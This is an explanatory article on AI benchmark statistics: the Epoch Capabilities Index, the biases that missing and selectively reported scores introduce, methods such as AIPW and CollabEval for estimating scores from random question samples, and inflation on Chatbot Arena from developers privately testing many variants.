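R's scores put it 20 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 20 points below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 40 points harder. P is 10 points above the old benchmark's difficulty, and Q is 10 points below the new one's. Q is therefore 20 points more capable than P, although they never took the same test.

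The comparison depends entirely on R. If R had scored 18% on the new benchmark, perhaps because a developer used a better setup, the gap between the benchmarks would shrink to 35 points and Q's lead over P would shrink to 15. Every other model scored only on the new benchmark would also drop five points relative to P. The real fit also has to estimate the slopes, so it needs several models like R, and their errors partly cancel.

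Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped every model with three scores or fewer. When they loosened this rule, most estimates stayed similar, but more models came out implausibly strong or weak. They also suspect that the fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model had done well on those yet and scores near zero give little information about where the 50% point lies.

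### The Bayesian fit

Epoch used to find the single best-fitting set of values and estimate the uncertainty by refitting the index to resampled data. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, announced a replacement that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The new fit produces thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, all plausible given the scores. A model's ECI is its average capability across these sets, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. To compare two models, one can calculate the share of sets in which the first has the higher capability.

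The fit needs a rule for how far real scores scatter around expected ones. Epoch uses a beta distribution, which can only produce values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score,

score ~ Beta(μk, (1 − μ)k), where k = 1 / (4v²) − 1

Here v is the benchmark's noise, the standard deviation of scores when the expected score is 50%, and the fit estimates it separately for each benchmark. For an expected score μ, the standard deviation is 2v√(μ(1 − μ)), which shrinks as μ approaches 0 or 1. If v is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 9 at 72% and about 4 at 95%. With that much noise, a single score of 72% on ARC-AGI would be compatible with any capability from about 148 to 152, and somewhat beyond.

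To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Previously, any four scores were enough. On ARC-AGI, going from 48% to 49% corresponds to a capability gain of 0.2 points, but going from 98% to 99% corresponds to more than three points. Four scores of 98% or 99% would show that a model is strong, but not how strong. Once a model qualifies, the index includes all its scores, even those outside that range.

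Scores of 0% and 100% cause a further problem because a beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. These cutoffs are a convention. On ARC-AGI's curve, 99.9% is 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% would be 44 points above it. A model's other scores limit the effect, but within weeks of the change, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice matters. Perfect scores occur even on hard benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page comparing that model with others, lists a best score of 100% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

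The intervals can be wide. In Epoch's table of September 2026, which still used the older method, GPT-5.2 had an ECI of 153.3, with an interval from 151.7 to 155.1. Qwen3-Max had an ECI of 143.8 and a much wider interval, from 140.5 to 157.8. The top of that interval is a full year of frontier progress above the central estimate.

Values also change over time, because every new score changes the estimates for the benchmarks and therefore for all the other models. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October it was at 166, level with Gemini 4 Argon, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

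### What the fit does with a gap

Suppose a model has a general capability of 145, but its developer trained it especially for ARC-AGI, so it scores 72% on that test instead of the expected 48%. If the developer reports only this score, the formula would estimate the model's capability at 150. The extra five points correspond to about four months of frontier progress.

The four-score rule would keep this model out of the index, and three more scores could correct most of the error in its estimate. If the model scored 48% on three other benchmarks with the same difficulty and slope, the estimate would fall to about 146. But if the developer reported four benchmarks and had trained the model for all of them, the estimate would be 150 again, with a fairly narrow interval because the four scores agree.

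The fitting procedure finds parameter values that make the product of the observed scores' probabilities large. A missing score adds no factor to this product, whether the benchmark was too expensive to run or the developer disliked the result. The fit therefore does not account for why a score is missing, which is safe if scores are missing at random in Rubin's sense.

Many gaps do little harm. Nobody needs to run the latest models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, because they would get almost everything right. That gap depends on the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, which the fit estimates anyway. Gaps do harm when they depend on the residual, the actual score minus the score the formula predicts. For example, if a developer withholds the results that fall below a model's general level, the fit overrates the model, as BenchPress would.

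Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may publish only their best scores. To counter this, Epoch runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself and takes results for another 32 from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are high or low. Only the other 14 rely on developers' reports. Most of those are older tests, such as MMLU and HellaSwag, so selective reporting probably affects the index values of early models more than those of recent ones.

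This protects well against withheld scores but not against special training, because a model trained for ARC-AGI would get its 72% no matter who ran the test. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the leading closed ones than they are. Epoch also keeps each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, so models tested at many settings have more chances of a lucky result.

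Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such inflation. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. They estimated every model's capability twice, once from nine recent optimized-for benchmarks and once from ten others. The estimates from the first group were higher by 0.12 units on the paper's own scale, or roughly three ECI points. Random splits of the benchmarks produced differences that large fairly often, with an average p-value of 0.22, so the result could be chance. However, with so few benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a real effect of this size. It also compared groups of benchmarks, so it would not detect one developer leaving out one bad result.

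### Predicting METR's time horizons

A stricter check is to predict a result that played no part in the fit. METR measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually half the time. METR's measurements were not among the 38 benchmarks in the 2025 paper, so Ho and colleagues could test whether capability predicted them. They used a random 60% of the models with known time horizons to fit a line and the other 40% to check it. The line was

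time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The fit gives a time horizon of about 7 minutes for GPT-4o, which has a capability of 1.77 on the paper's scale, and about three hours for GPT-5, which has 2.65. The fit had an R² of 0.85, meaning that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

Single benchmarks mostly did worse. GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, reached 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. The other 20 shared fewer than five models with METR's data, so Ho and colleagues could not test them. Combining benchmarks helped partly because it made more models usable, including those never tested on GPQA Diamond.

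Only about two dozen models had both a capability estimate and a time horizon, which leaves about ten for the check. Ho and colleagues discounted FrontierMath's R² of 0.97 because it was based on around ten models, so the 0.85 deserves some of the same caution.

Another problem is that capabilities and time horizons both rose steeply between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and any two quantities that rise together will be strongly correlated. Predicting which of two models released in the same month has the longer time horizon would be harder and more useful. The ten best models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of one another, a gap that the formula converts to a twofold difference in time horizon.

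When the index launched, a five-point increase in ECI corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Someone who assumed the specially trained model's score was 150 would therefore expect it to handle tasks about twice as long as it could. Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the benchmarks in the index, so anyone repeating the test would have to remove them first.

### What the residuals reveal

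Once a model has a place on the index, each of its known scores has a residual, which is the actual score minus the one the index predicts. If a model's other results put it at 145, which predicts 48% on ARC-AGI, and it scores 72%, the residual is +24 points. The gap could come from luck, special training, leaked test questions or real skill at puzzles, and one residual isn't enough to tell which.

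A pattern across a developer's models is more informative. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on tasks involving images.

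Such patterns show up only if someone publishes both weak and strong results. If Anthropic's models had been scored only on coding benchmarks, the fitted estimate of their general capability would have been higher and the residuals would have been small. Small residuals are therefore reassuring only when a model has taken varied tests.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to all the models together. This method finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation among models. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it resembles the ECI. The second was borderline distinguishable from random data, and the rest looked like noise.

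The second component gave high weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to vision tests and the hardest math. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The smaller of the two factors in BenchPress also had coding and competition math at opposite ends.

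Missing scores also affect this analysis, because principal component analysis needs a complete table. Epoch filled each gap using the five most similar models, which for a Claude model probably include other Claude models. This could make one developer's models look more alike than they are and so strengthen a component linked to the developer. The residuals needed no filling and show a similar pattern, so the filling is unlikely to explain all of it.

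One number may work as well as it does because a single underlying ability drives performance on all sorts of tasks. Alternatively, the abilities may be separate, and developers may improve them all at once because customers want them all. Epoch calls these the "deep" and "contingent" explanations. It considers the second component, Claudiness, slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced math.

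The two explanations fit the published scores about equally well, but they differ on how well those scores predict a missing one. If one ability determines performance on every test, a model's known scores are a good guide to its score on an unusual test. But if developers build each ability separately, the known scores don't predict how the model would do on skills its developer didn't work on.

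### One number or several

With a single capability per model and positive slopes, a model predicted to outscore another on one benchmark is predicted to outscore it on all of them. But most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, while many models have shown the reverse pattern. No single scale can produce both orderings. Epoch acknowledges in its FAQ that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field.

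*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a separate objection to the ECI's units. It compares the index to IQ and argues that the spacing of its points comes from modeling assumptions. Epoch describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. But when Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it fitted the scores equally well. On a straight line, going from 72% to 96% takes the same gain in capability as going from 48% to 72%, while on ARC-AGI's S-shaped curve it takes more than twice as much. The scores can't show which spacing is right, so rankings and rough comparisons are safer than claims about exact distances.

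A high ECI also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two at the top of the index.

One way to handle uneven ability is to publish separate indexes, as Epoch does for math, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the general index. Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166, a math score of 170 and a software score of 164. The math score means that it did as well on math benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 170 would. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general ECI, 164, but a higher software score, 167, so a buyer who chose between the two for coding by general ECI would have picked the wrong one.

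A more thorough answer is to give each model several abilities within one fit. With two abilities, the formula becomes

performance = σ(w₁ × ability₁ + w₂ × ability₂ − difficulty)

where w₁ and w₂ reflect how much the benchmark depends on each ability. Suppose a model has a coding ability of 2 and a vision ability of 0. A coding benchmark has weights of 1 and 0.2 and a difficulty of 1, so the model should score σ(2 − 1), or 73%. A vision benchmark has the same difficulty but the weights reversed, so the model should score σ(0.4 − 1), or 35%. If only the coding result is public, a single-axis index that rates the two benchmarks as equally hard and equally steep will predict 73% on both.

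Estimating the extra abilities takes much more data. A model with four scores, the minimum for the ECI, would have just enough to determine four abilities, with none left to check the fit. Many sets of axes can also explain the same scores equally well, just as a map can use north and east or any other pair of directions. Analysts therefore have to add assumptions, such as that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. When a model has few scores, its estimated position on some axes may depend mostly on those assumptions.

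Using several axes also cannot recover an ability that nobody tested. If the coding model has no vision scores, a two-axis fit can only estimate its vision ability from other models. But it should report a wide range for the missing score, whereas the single-axis index would give 73% and understate the uncertainty.

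## Predicting models that are stronger than any tested before

An evaluator who cannot afford to run a model on a whole benchmark can run it on some of the questions and predict its results on the rest. The missing results are then answers to individual questions, and the evaluator chooses which ones are missing. This choice matters because most prediction methods fail on a model that is better than all its predecessors, but a method that relies on the missing questions being chosen at random does not.

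### Eleven methods on nineteen benchmarks

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* compares 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and ImageNet, a set of 50,000 photographs to classify. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt collected question-by-question results for at least 83 models on each benchmark and divided the models into "source" and "target" groups. Each method estimated a target model's score on the full benchmark from that model's answers to only 50 questions and the source models' answers to every question. The error is the average absolute difference between estimated and true scores, in percentage points.

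The simplest method tests the target model on 50 random questions and reports the share it got right. A slightly better method also uses 50 random questions, but fits a ridge regression (a linear regression that keeps its weights small) on the source models to predict the full score from the answers to those questions. It then applies the same weights to the target model's answers.

Zhang and colleagues ran two versions of the test. For interpolation, they picked a random three-quarters of the models as sources and used the rest as targets, so most targets had sources of similar strength. For extrapolation, the sources were the weakest half of the models and the targets were the strongest 30%. These are the average errors for eight of the methods:

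| Method | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Lasso (regression that also picks the questions) | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Weighted average of "anchor" questions | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Item response theory (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
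| Random sample plus correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

In interpolation, regression on a random sample did better than most of the more elaborate methods. Its error was on average 37% lower than that of the plain average, compared with 30% lower for GP-IRT, the best of the earlier methods. Searching through 10,000 samples for the best one increased the reduction to only 42%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that choosing the questions cleverly matters much less than learning how the sample relates to the whole.

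When extrapolating to stronger models, the same regression was off by 13.6 points with 50 questions, about three times the plain average's error of 4.6. With 200 questions, the plain average's error fell to 2.0 points, but the regression's only fell to 11.1. A larger sample mostly reduces noise, so the error that persists as the sample grows is bias.

This test is harder than predicting most real releases, because it skips the fifth of models between the two groups, whereas a new model is often only a little better than the previous best. *Zipbench* (2026), which introduces another method for shrinking benchmarks, reports an easier test that uses the weakest 75% of models to predict stronger ones. Its method had an error of 3.2 points on the stronger models, compared with 3.0 when predicting weaker models from stronger ones. The small difference is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't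 include the plain average of a random sample, so it doesn't show whether the method is more accurate than that simpler estimate. A linear method in the same comparison was off by 28 points on the stronger models.

### Why a new best model is hard to predict

Suppose every source model failed the same 40 questions of a 100-question benchmark, so their scores came entirely from the other 60. The regression gives the 40 hard questions no weight, because the source models' results on them never varied. If a new model solves all 60 ordinary questions and 30 of the hard ones, its true score is 90, but the regression will predict about 60, the score of a source model that got every ordinary question right. Sampling more of the hard questions won't help, because the answers don't affect the prediction.

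Less extreme cases have a similar problem. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found that their own regression method overrated the weakest models and underrated the strongest. Regression tends to pull predictions for unusual cases toward the average of its training data. Bowyer and colleagues also select questions of medium difficulty, which are the most informative about typical models, but a much stronger model might get all of them right. They therefore advise against using their question sets on models far better or worse than the source models.

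In the table, too, the methods that held up best rely heavily on the target model's own answers, either averaging them or using them to estimate its ability. The methods that did worst mostly use those answers as inputs to a formula fitted to other models.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each target resembled the sources:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

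Two models that each get 80% of questions right would agree on 68% of them by chance, since both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A target model's similarity is its average similarity to all the source models. For nearly every method except the plain average, errors were larger on less similar targets, even after adjusting for scores near 0 or 100 being easier to estimate. But the correlations were often weak, so average similarity is only part of the explanation. For regression on a random sample, the correlation was stronger than −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks.

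Whether a model comes from an unfamiliar developer seems to matter less than whether it is stronger than the models tested before. When Bowyer and colleagues held out whole families of models, the gap between the best methods narrowed, but their regression generally still performed best. When the target models were stronger than the source models, the regression did worse than a method that corrects its predictions with a random sample.

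These results seem to conflict with BenchPress, which predicted strong models more accurately than weak ones. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on whole benchmarks from scores on other benchmarks, and their table contains many recent models. When they hid one of GPT-5.5's scores, the table usually still included comparable models' results on the same benchmark. Even in their test on new releases, most models resembled an earlier one. In the extrapolation test, by contrast, every source model was weaker than every target.

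The mathematics doesn't explain the difference, because the principal component method in the table above also fills gaps using a few latent factors, and its error rose from 3.7 points to 14.9. A high score doesn't by itself make a model hard to predict. On ImageNet, regression had less than half the plain average's error when the source models covered the full range of accuracy, but it did much worse on the best target models when every source was below 80%.

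### Correcting the prediction with a random sample

The remedy starts with choosing the questions randomly. If the evaluator draws n of a benchmark's N questions at random, each question has a probability of n/N of being in the sample, whatever the model would answer. The unmeasured answers are then missing completely at random, and the evaluator knows this because they chose the sampling method.

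The sample can therefore reveal how wrong the predictions are on average. The evaluator:

1. runs the model on the random sample;
2. predicts the result on every question in the benchmark, including those in the sample;
3. averages all the predictions;
4. calculates how far the predictions were from the real results in the sample, on average;
5. adds that average error to the average prediction.

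In symbols, with y for a real result and ŷ for a predicted one,

estimate = (average ŷ on all N questions) + (average of y − ŷ on the n sampled questions)

Suppose that a benchmark has 600 short questions and 400 long ones. Based on older models, the evaluator predicts that a new model will solve 70% of the short questions and 30% of the long ones, or 54% overall. In fact it would solve 95% and 60%, for a true score of 81%. The evaluator can afford 50 questions. A typical draw would contain 30 short questions and 20 long ones, but either kind can be overrepresented by chance, as in these two draws:

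| Short | Long | Real score on sample | Predicted score on sample | Average error | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 15 | 84% | 58% | +26 | 54 + 26 = 80% |
| 25 | 25 | 78% | 50% | +28 | 54 + 28 = 82% |

The uncorrected prediction is 27 points too low. The plain average of the sample is three points off, in opposite directions for the two draws, because the first has too many short questions and the second too few. The corrected estimate is one point off. If every prediction had been 20 points lower, the corrected estimates would have been the same, because the average error would have grown by exactly 20 points. The method therefore works for a new best model, even though predictions based on older models may be far too low, because the average error in the sample is used to correct them.

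Statisticians call this an augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimator, which is the AIPW in the first table. The general form is

estimate = (1/N) × [sum of ŷ on all questions + sum of (y − ŷ)/π on the sampled ones]

where π is the probability that a question was in the sample. If π is 1/20, each sampled question stands in for 20, so its error counts 20 times. The probabilities don't have to be equal. An evaluator could sample expensive questions less often, as long as every question has some chance and the evaluator knows what it is. When π is n/N for every question, this reduces to the earlier formula.

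The same estimate can also be written as

estimate = (average y on the sample) − (average ŷ on the sample − average ŷ on all questions)

This is the control-variate form. It corrects the plain average for a sample that happened to be easy or hard, by subtracting the difference between the average prediction on the sample and the average prediction overall. In the first draw, the predictions average 58% on the sample and 54% overall, which suggests the sample was four points too easy, so the estimate drops from 84% to 80%.

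The correction can't remove luck that the predictions don't capture, such as whether the model happens to solve the long questions drawn. The two draws above have less of this luck than most. In this example, the correction would lower the standard error from about 5.5 points for the plain average to about 5.0. When the sample is a small part of the benchmark, the correction removes at most a share ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real results. It would therefore reduce the standard error by at most about 29% with a correlation of 0.7, and at most about 13% with a correlation of 0.5.

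Zhang and colleagues found that, with 50 questions, AIPW's error was 30% lower than the plain average's in interpolation and 13% lower in extrapolation to stronger models, where AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. With 200 questions, the reduction for stronger models was only 2%. AIPW is therefore safe to use on frontier models, but it doesn't reduce the error much.

Zhang and colleagues add that a plain average over twice as many questions beats every method, even in interpolation, but their averages support this only in extrapolation. There, the plain average of 100 questions was off by 3.1 points and AIPW with 50 questions by 4.0. In interpolation, regression with 50 questions was off by 2.9 points and the plain average of 100 by 3.3. For a new best model, running more questions may be simpler than collecting every older model's answers.

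### CollabEval

The correction saves more when the predictions are better. In *CollabEval* (July 2026), Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research try to improve the predictions. They build a table with one row per model and one column per question. Older models have mostly full rows, while new models have results only on a random sample of questions. An algorithm fills the gaps using a few latent factors, much as BenchPress does for whole benchmarks, and the sample then corrects the average.

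The new models' answers are used both to fit the predictions and to measure their error. Predictions usually look more accurate than they are on the data used to fit them, which would make the correction too small. Fisch and colleagues therefore split the sampled questions into ten parts. They hide the new models' answers to one part, fill the table without them, and compare the predictions with the hidden answers. They then repeat this for the other nine parts.

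They also multiply the adjustment in the control-variate form by a number λ, chosen to minimize the variance:

λ = covariance of y and ŷ / variance of ŷ

If the predictions have no relation to the real results, λ is zero and the estimate is the plain average. In the example above, the predicted scores for short and long questions differ by 40 points, while the real scores differ by 35. The best λ is 35/40, or 0.875, which changes the two estimates from 80% and 82% to 80.5% and 81.5%. In large samples, using the best λ guarantees that the method is at least as precise as the plain average. The evaluator has to estimate λ from the sample, though, so a very small sample could give a worse result.

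Fisch and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks, including MMLU, SWE-bench and a translation test covering 55 languages. On average, it needed about 45% of the questions to match the precision of a plain average over 60%, which saved about a quarter of the runs. When the sample was a small part of the benchmark, the confidence intervals were over 20% narrower on average for a model's score and over 30% narrower for the difference between two new models. The best results for that difference came when both models answered the same questions. The 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. Filling in missing results with uncorrected predictions gave unreliable intervals and was sometimes less accurate than ignoring the predictions.

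The run closest to an extrapolation test kept only the lowest-scoring older models. The intervals remained reliable, and the method still beat the plain average, though by less than with randomly chosen older models. This was a fairly easy test because the new models had answered half the questions.

### When models have answered different questions

CollabEval needs older models with results on many of the same questions, but real collections of results often have many more gaps. In Every Eval Ever, a shared archive of evaluation results, only 15% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have results, and 59% of pairs of models have no benchmark in common.

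One approach is to use the text of the answers as well as the scores. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. They use these numbers to place models that give similar answers close together on a map, then predict a new model's score from the known scores of nearby models. They report that this can cut the number of questions needed more than tenfold.

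On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, the method was off by 9.0 points after one question, while the plain average was off by 9.6 points after 16. But guessing the average score of the other models, without asking the new model anything, was off by only 9.3 points. Much of the apparent reduction in questions needed therefore comes from knowing how models usually score. The method's advantage was clearer after 16 questions, when its error was 5.1 points. On math, its error after 64 questions was 7.0 points, compared with 3.9 for the plain average.

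The method also requires every model to have answered the same questions. In November, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, removed this requirement by comparing answers to similar questions:

similarity of two models = sum of (question similarity × answer similarity) / sum of question similarity

The similarity of two models is a weighted average over every pairing of a question that one model answered with a question that the other answered. The similarity of the answers in each pair is weighted by the similarity of the questions. Suppose model A answered one question and model B answered two others. A's question has a similarity of 0.9 to B's first question and 0.1 to B's second, and the similarities of the answers are 0.8 and 0.2. The similarity of the models is then (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.74. The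 models have no question in common, but the result depends mostly on their answers to the two most similar questions.

The researchers tested this on 93 models from HELM, a public benchmark suite, and 45 from Every Eval Ever. For each target model, they left out all models from the same developer. On HELM, the new method with one question per task was about as accurate as a plain average of four. On Every Eval Ever, the new method had an error of 7.0 points with one question, compared with 8.1 points for the plain average with eight. Combining the two methods lowered the error to 5.0 points with eight questions.

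The method can also predict a model's score on a benchmark it has not been tested on, using its answers on other benchmarks. Combined with a factor method like the one in BenchPress, it lowered the error on Every Eval Ever by 28%, from 9.6 points to 6.9. On HELM, with all 93 models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

These methods have no correction for a model stronger than all the others. The November version averages the known scores of the five most similar models, and an average can't be higher than the highest score in it, so this method will underrate a new record-holder unless the model's own sampled answers raise the estimate. In both tests, the researchers also removed results at random from fuller data, whereas Helm and colleagues acknowledge that real gaps are related to how well a model is expected to do.

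### Who has to choose the questions

The correction works only if the evaluator can run the model and chooses which answers will be missing. The evaluator must also draw the questions at random, because picking those that seem most informative could produce a sample on which the predictions are unusually good or bad. The average error on that sample would then not apply to the rest of the benchmark.

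Suppose in the earlier example the developer runs 100 random questions, gets 81 right and publishes 50 of the correct answers as if they were a random sample. About 35 would be short and 15 long, so the predicted score on them would be 58% and the published score 100%. The correction would add the 42-point difference to the prediction of 54%, giving an estimate of 96% when the true score is 81%. The formula assumes each answer had a 1 in 20 chance of being seen, but wrong answers had no chance. When someone other than the evaluator chooses which results are missing, the probabilities have to come from a model of how that person chose.

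Technical failures, such as long answers that hit a time limit, can also bias a random sample. The evaluator can rerun the affected questions or, if the benchmark's rules count a timeout as a failure, score them as wrong. Replacing them with easier questions would reintroduce the selection bias that random sampling removed.

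## Chatbot Arena and the model variants that were never shown

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by people's votes. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. A multi-university group called LMSYS launched the leaderboard in 2023, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. Some developers privately tested many versions of a model on the leaderboard before choosing which one to release. The rejected versions' scores are missing not at random, and leaving them out makes the published score look better than it should.

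### From votes to ratings

Arena can't simply count wins, because a model that faced weak opponents would win more often. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The fitted strengths are those that make the recorded votes most probable, and Arena rescales them to ratings like those in chess. On the usual chess scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and a model with a 17-point lead should win 52% of the time.

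As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, shared opponents make it possible to compare models that were never matched against each other. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A's rating is 200 points above C's, and A should beat C 76% of the time.

This works only if the contest stays the same. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that it had changed. English requests fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly half in January 2025. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on the requests users sent while it was active. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model just before the mix of tasks changed altered the final ranking of all four.

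### Testing in private

The leaderboard's rules, published in March 2024 (LMSYS, 2024), limited the public list to models that outsiders could use. Developers could also test unreleased models under code names, and Arena published those scores only if the model was released. A developer could therefore enter several variants, compare their scores and release the one that scored highest.

To find out how often this happened, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had trained them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. The researchers found none from academic labs.

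These counts are approximate because models sometimes give the wrong identity, and the developers of another 14 are unknown. The researchers also couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes with these developers on Arena and had complained to the operators about how rarely its own model appeared.

### How much the best of several attempts gains

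Suppose a developer tests k equally good variants. Each variant's score is its true rating plus some luck, because a different set of voters would have produced a slightly different score. If F(x) is the probability that one score is at most x, the probability that all k are at most x is F(x)^k when the luck is independent. The best score therefore exceeds a typical one, on average, by

∫ [F(x) − F(x)^k] dx

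When k is at least 2 and F(x) is between 0 and 1, F(x)^k is smaller than F(x), so the difference is always positive. Singh and colleagues use this argument to prove that publishing the maximum overstates a model's strength.

If luck is normally distributed, the integral for ten attempts is about 1.5 times the standard deviation of a score, and for 27 attempts it is about 2.0 times.

The standard deviation depends on the number of votes. In 1,000 battles between evenly matched models, the share of wins has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, which is about 11 rating points. With 3,000 battles it is about 6 rating points. (Ties make both figures somewhat smaller.)

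| Equally good variants | Excess of the best, in standard deviations | Inflation after 1,000 votes each | Inflation after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

The first few variants add the most points. After 1,000 votes, going from one variant to ten adds 17 points, while going from ten to 27 adds five more.

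Variants can also share their luck. On a fixed benchmark, for example, all the variants of a model may happen to find the questions easy. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, each score can be written as

score = true rating + σ × (√ρ × shared luck + √(1 − ρ) × own luck)

where σ is the standard deviation. The shared part raises or lowers every variant equally, so choosing the best one can't exploit it. Only each variant's own luck matters, and the inflation becomes

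inflation = σ × √(1 − ρ) × constant for k

With 27 attempts, the inflation falls from 2.0 standard deviations to 1.4 if the correlation between the scores is 0.5, to 0.6 if it is 0.9, and to zero if the scores are identical.

Arena scores each variant on separate battles, so the chance errors in two variants' scores should be almost uncorrelated. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) estimated this correlation from 135,632 public battles. For five pairs of models from the same developer, it was between −0.05 and −0.02, which is consistent with zero. The figures in the table above therefore don't need to be reduced to account for correlated errors.

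### Why the estimates for Arena differ so much

Singh and colleagues' summary puts the gain from testing ten variants at about 100 points. A gain that large would require scores with a standard deviation of 65 points, six times the standard deviation that 1,000 votes produce. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had picked arbitrarily. The revised paper describes a simulation with actual battles and Bradley–Terry ratings, in which testing 20 variants gains about 50 points, but its summary still gives 100 points for ten.

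In LMArena's simulation, based on real Arena data, the inflation was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. This is close to the table's figure of 14 points, which ignores ties.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as inflation. Real variants differ in quality, so a developer who picks the one with the highest score is selecting partly for quality and partly for luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting the operators' reply, argues that the simulation doesn't separate the two, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

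Suppose, for example, that the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and that luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 11. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(25² + 11²), or about 27, and the best of 20 variants will score about 51 points above the average. Real differences account for 25² / (25² + 11²), or 84%, of that lead. The chosen variant's true rating is therefore about 43 points above average, and luck inflates its score by about 8.

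LMArena is right that luck inflates scores by perhaps 10 or 20 points rather than 100. But the developer in the example still gains 51 points over a rival who enters one variant without testing it, partly from votes supplied by volunteers. LMArena replied that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on Arena itself. In March 2025, they submitted two copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models between them. They also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had done about equally well in internal tests. These versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

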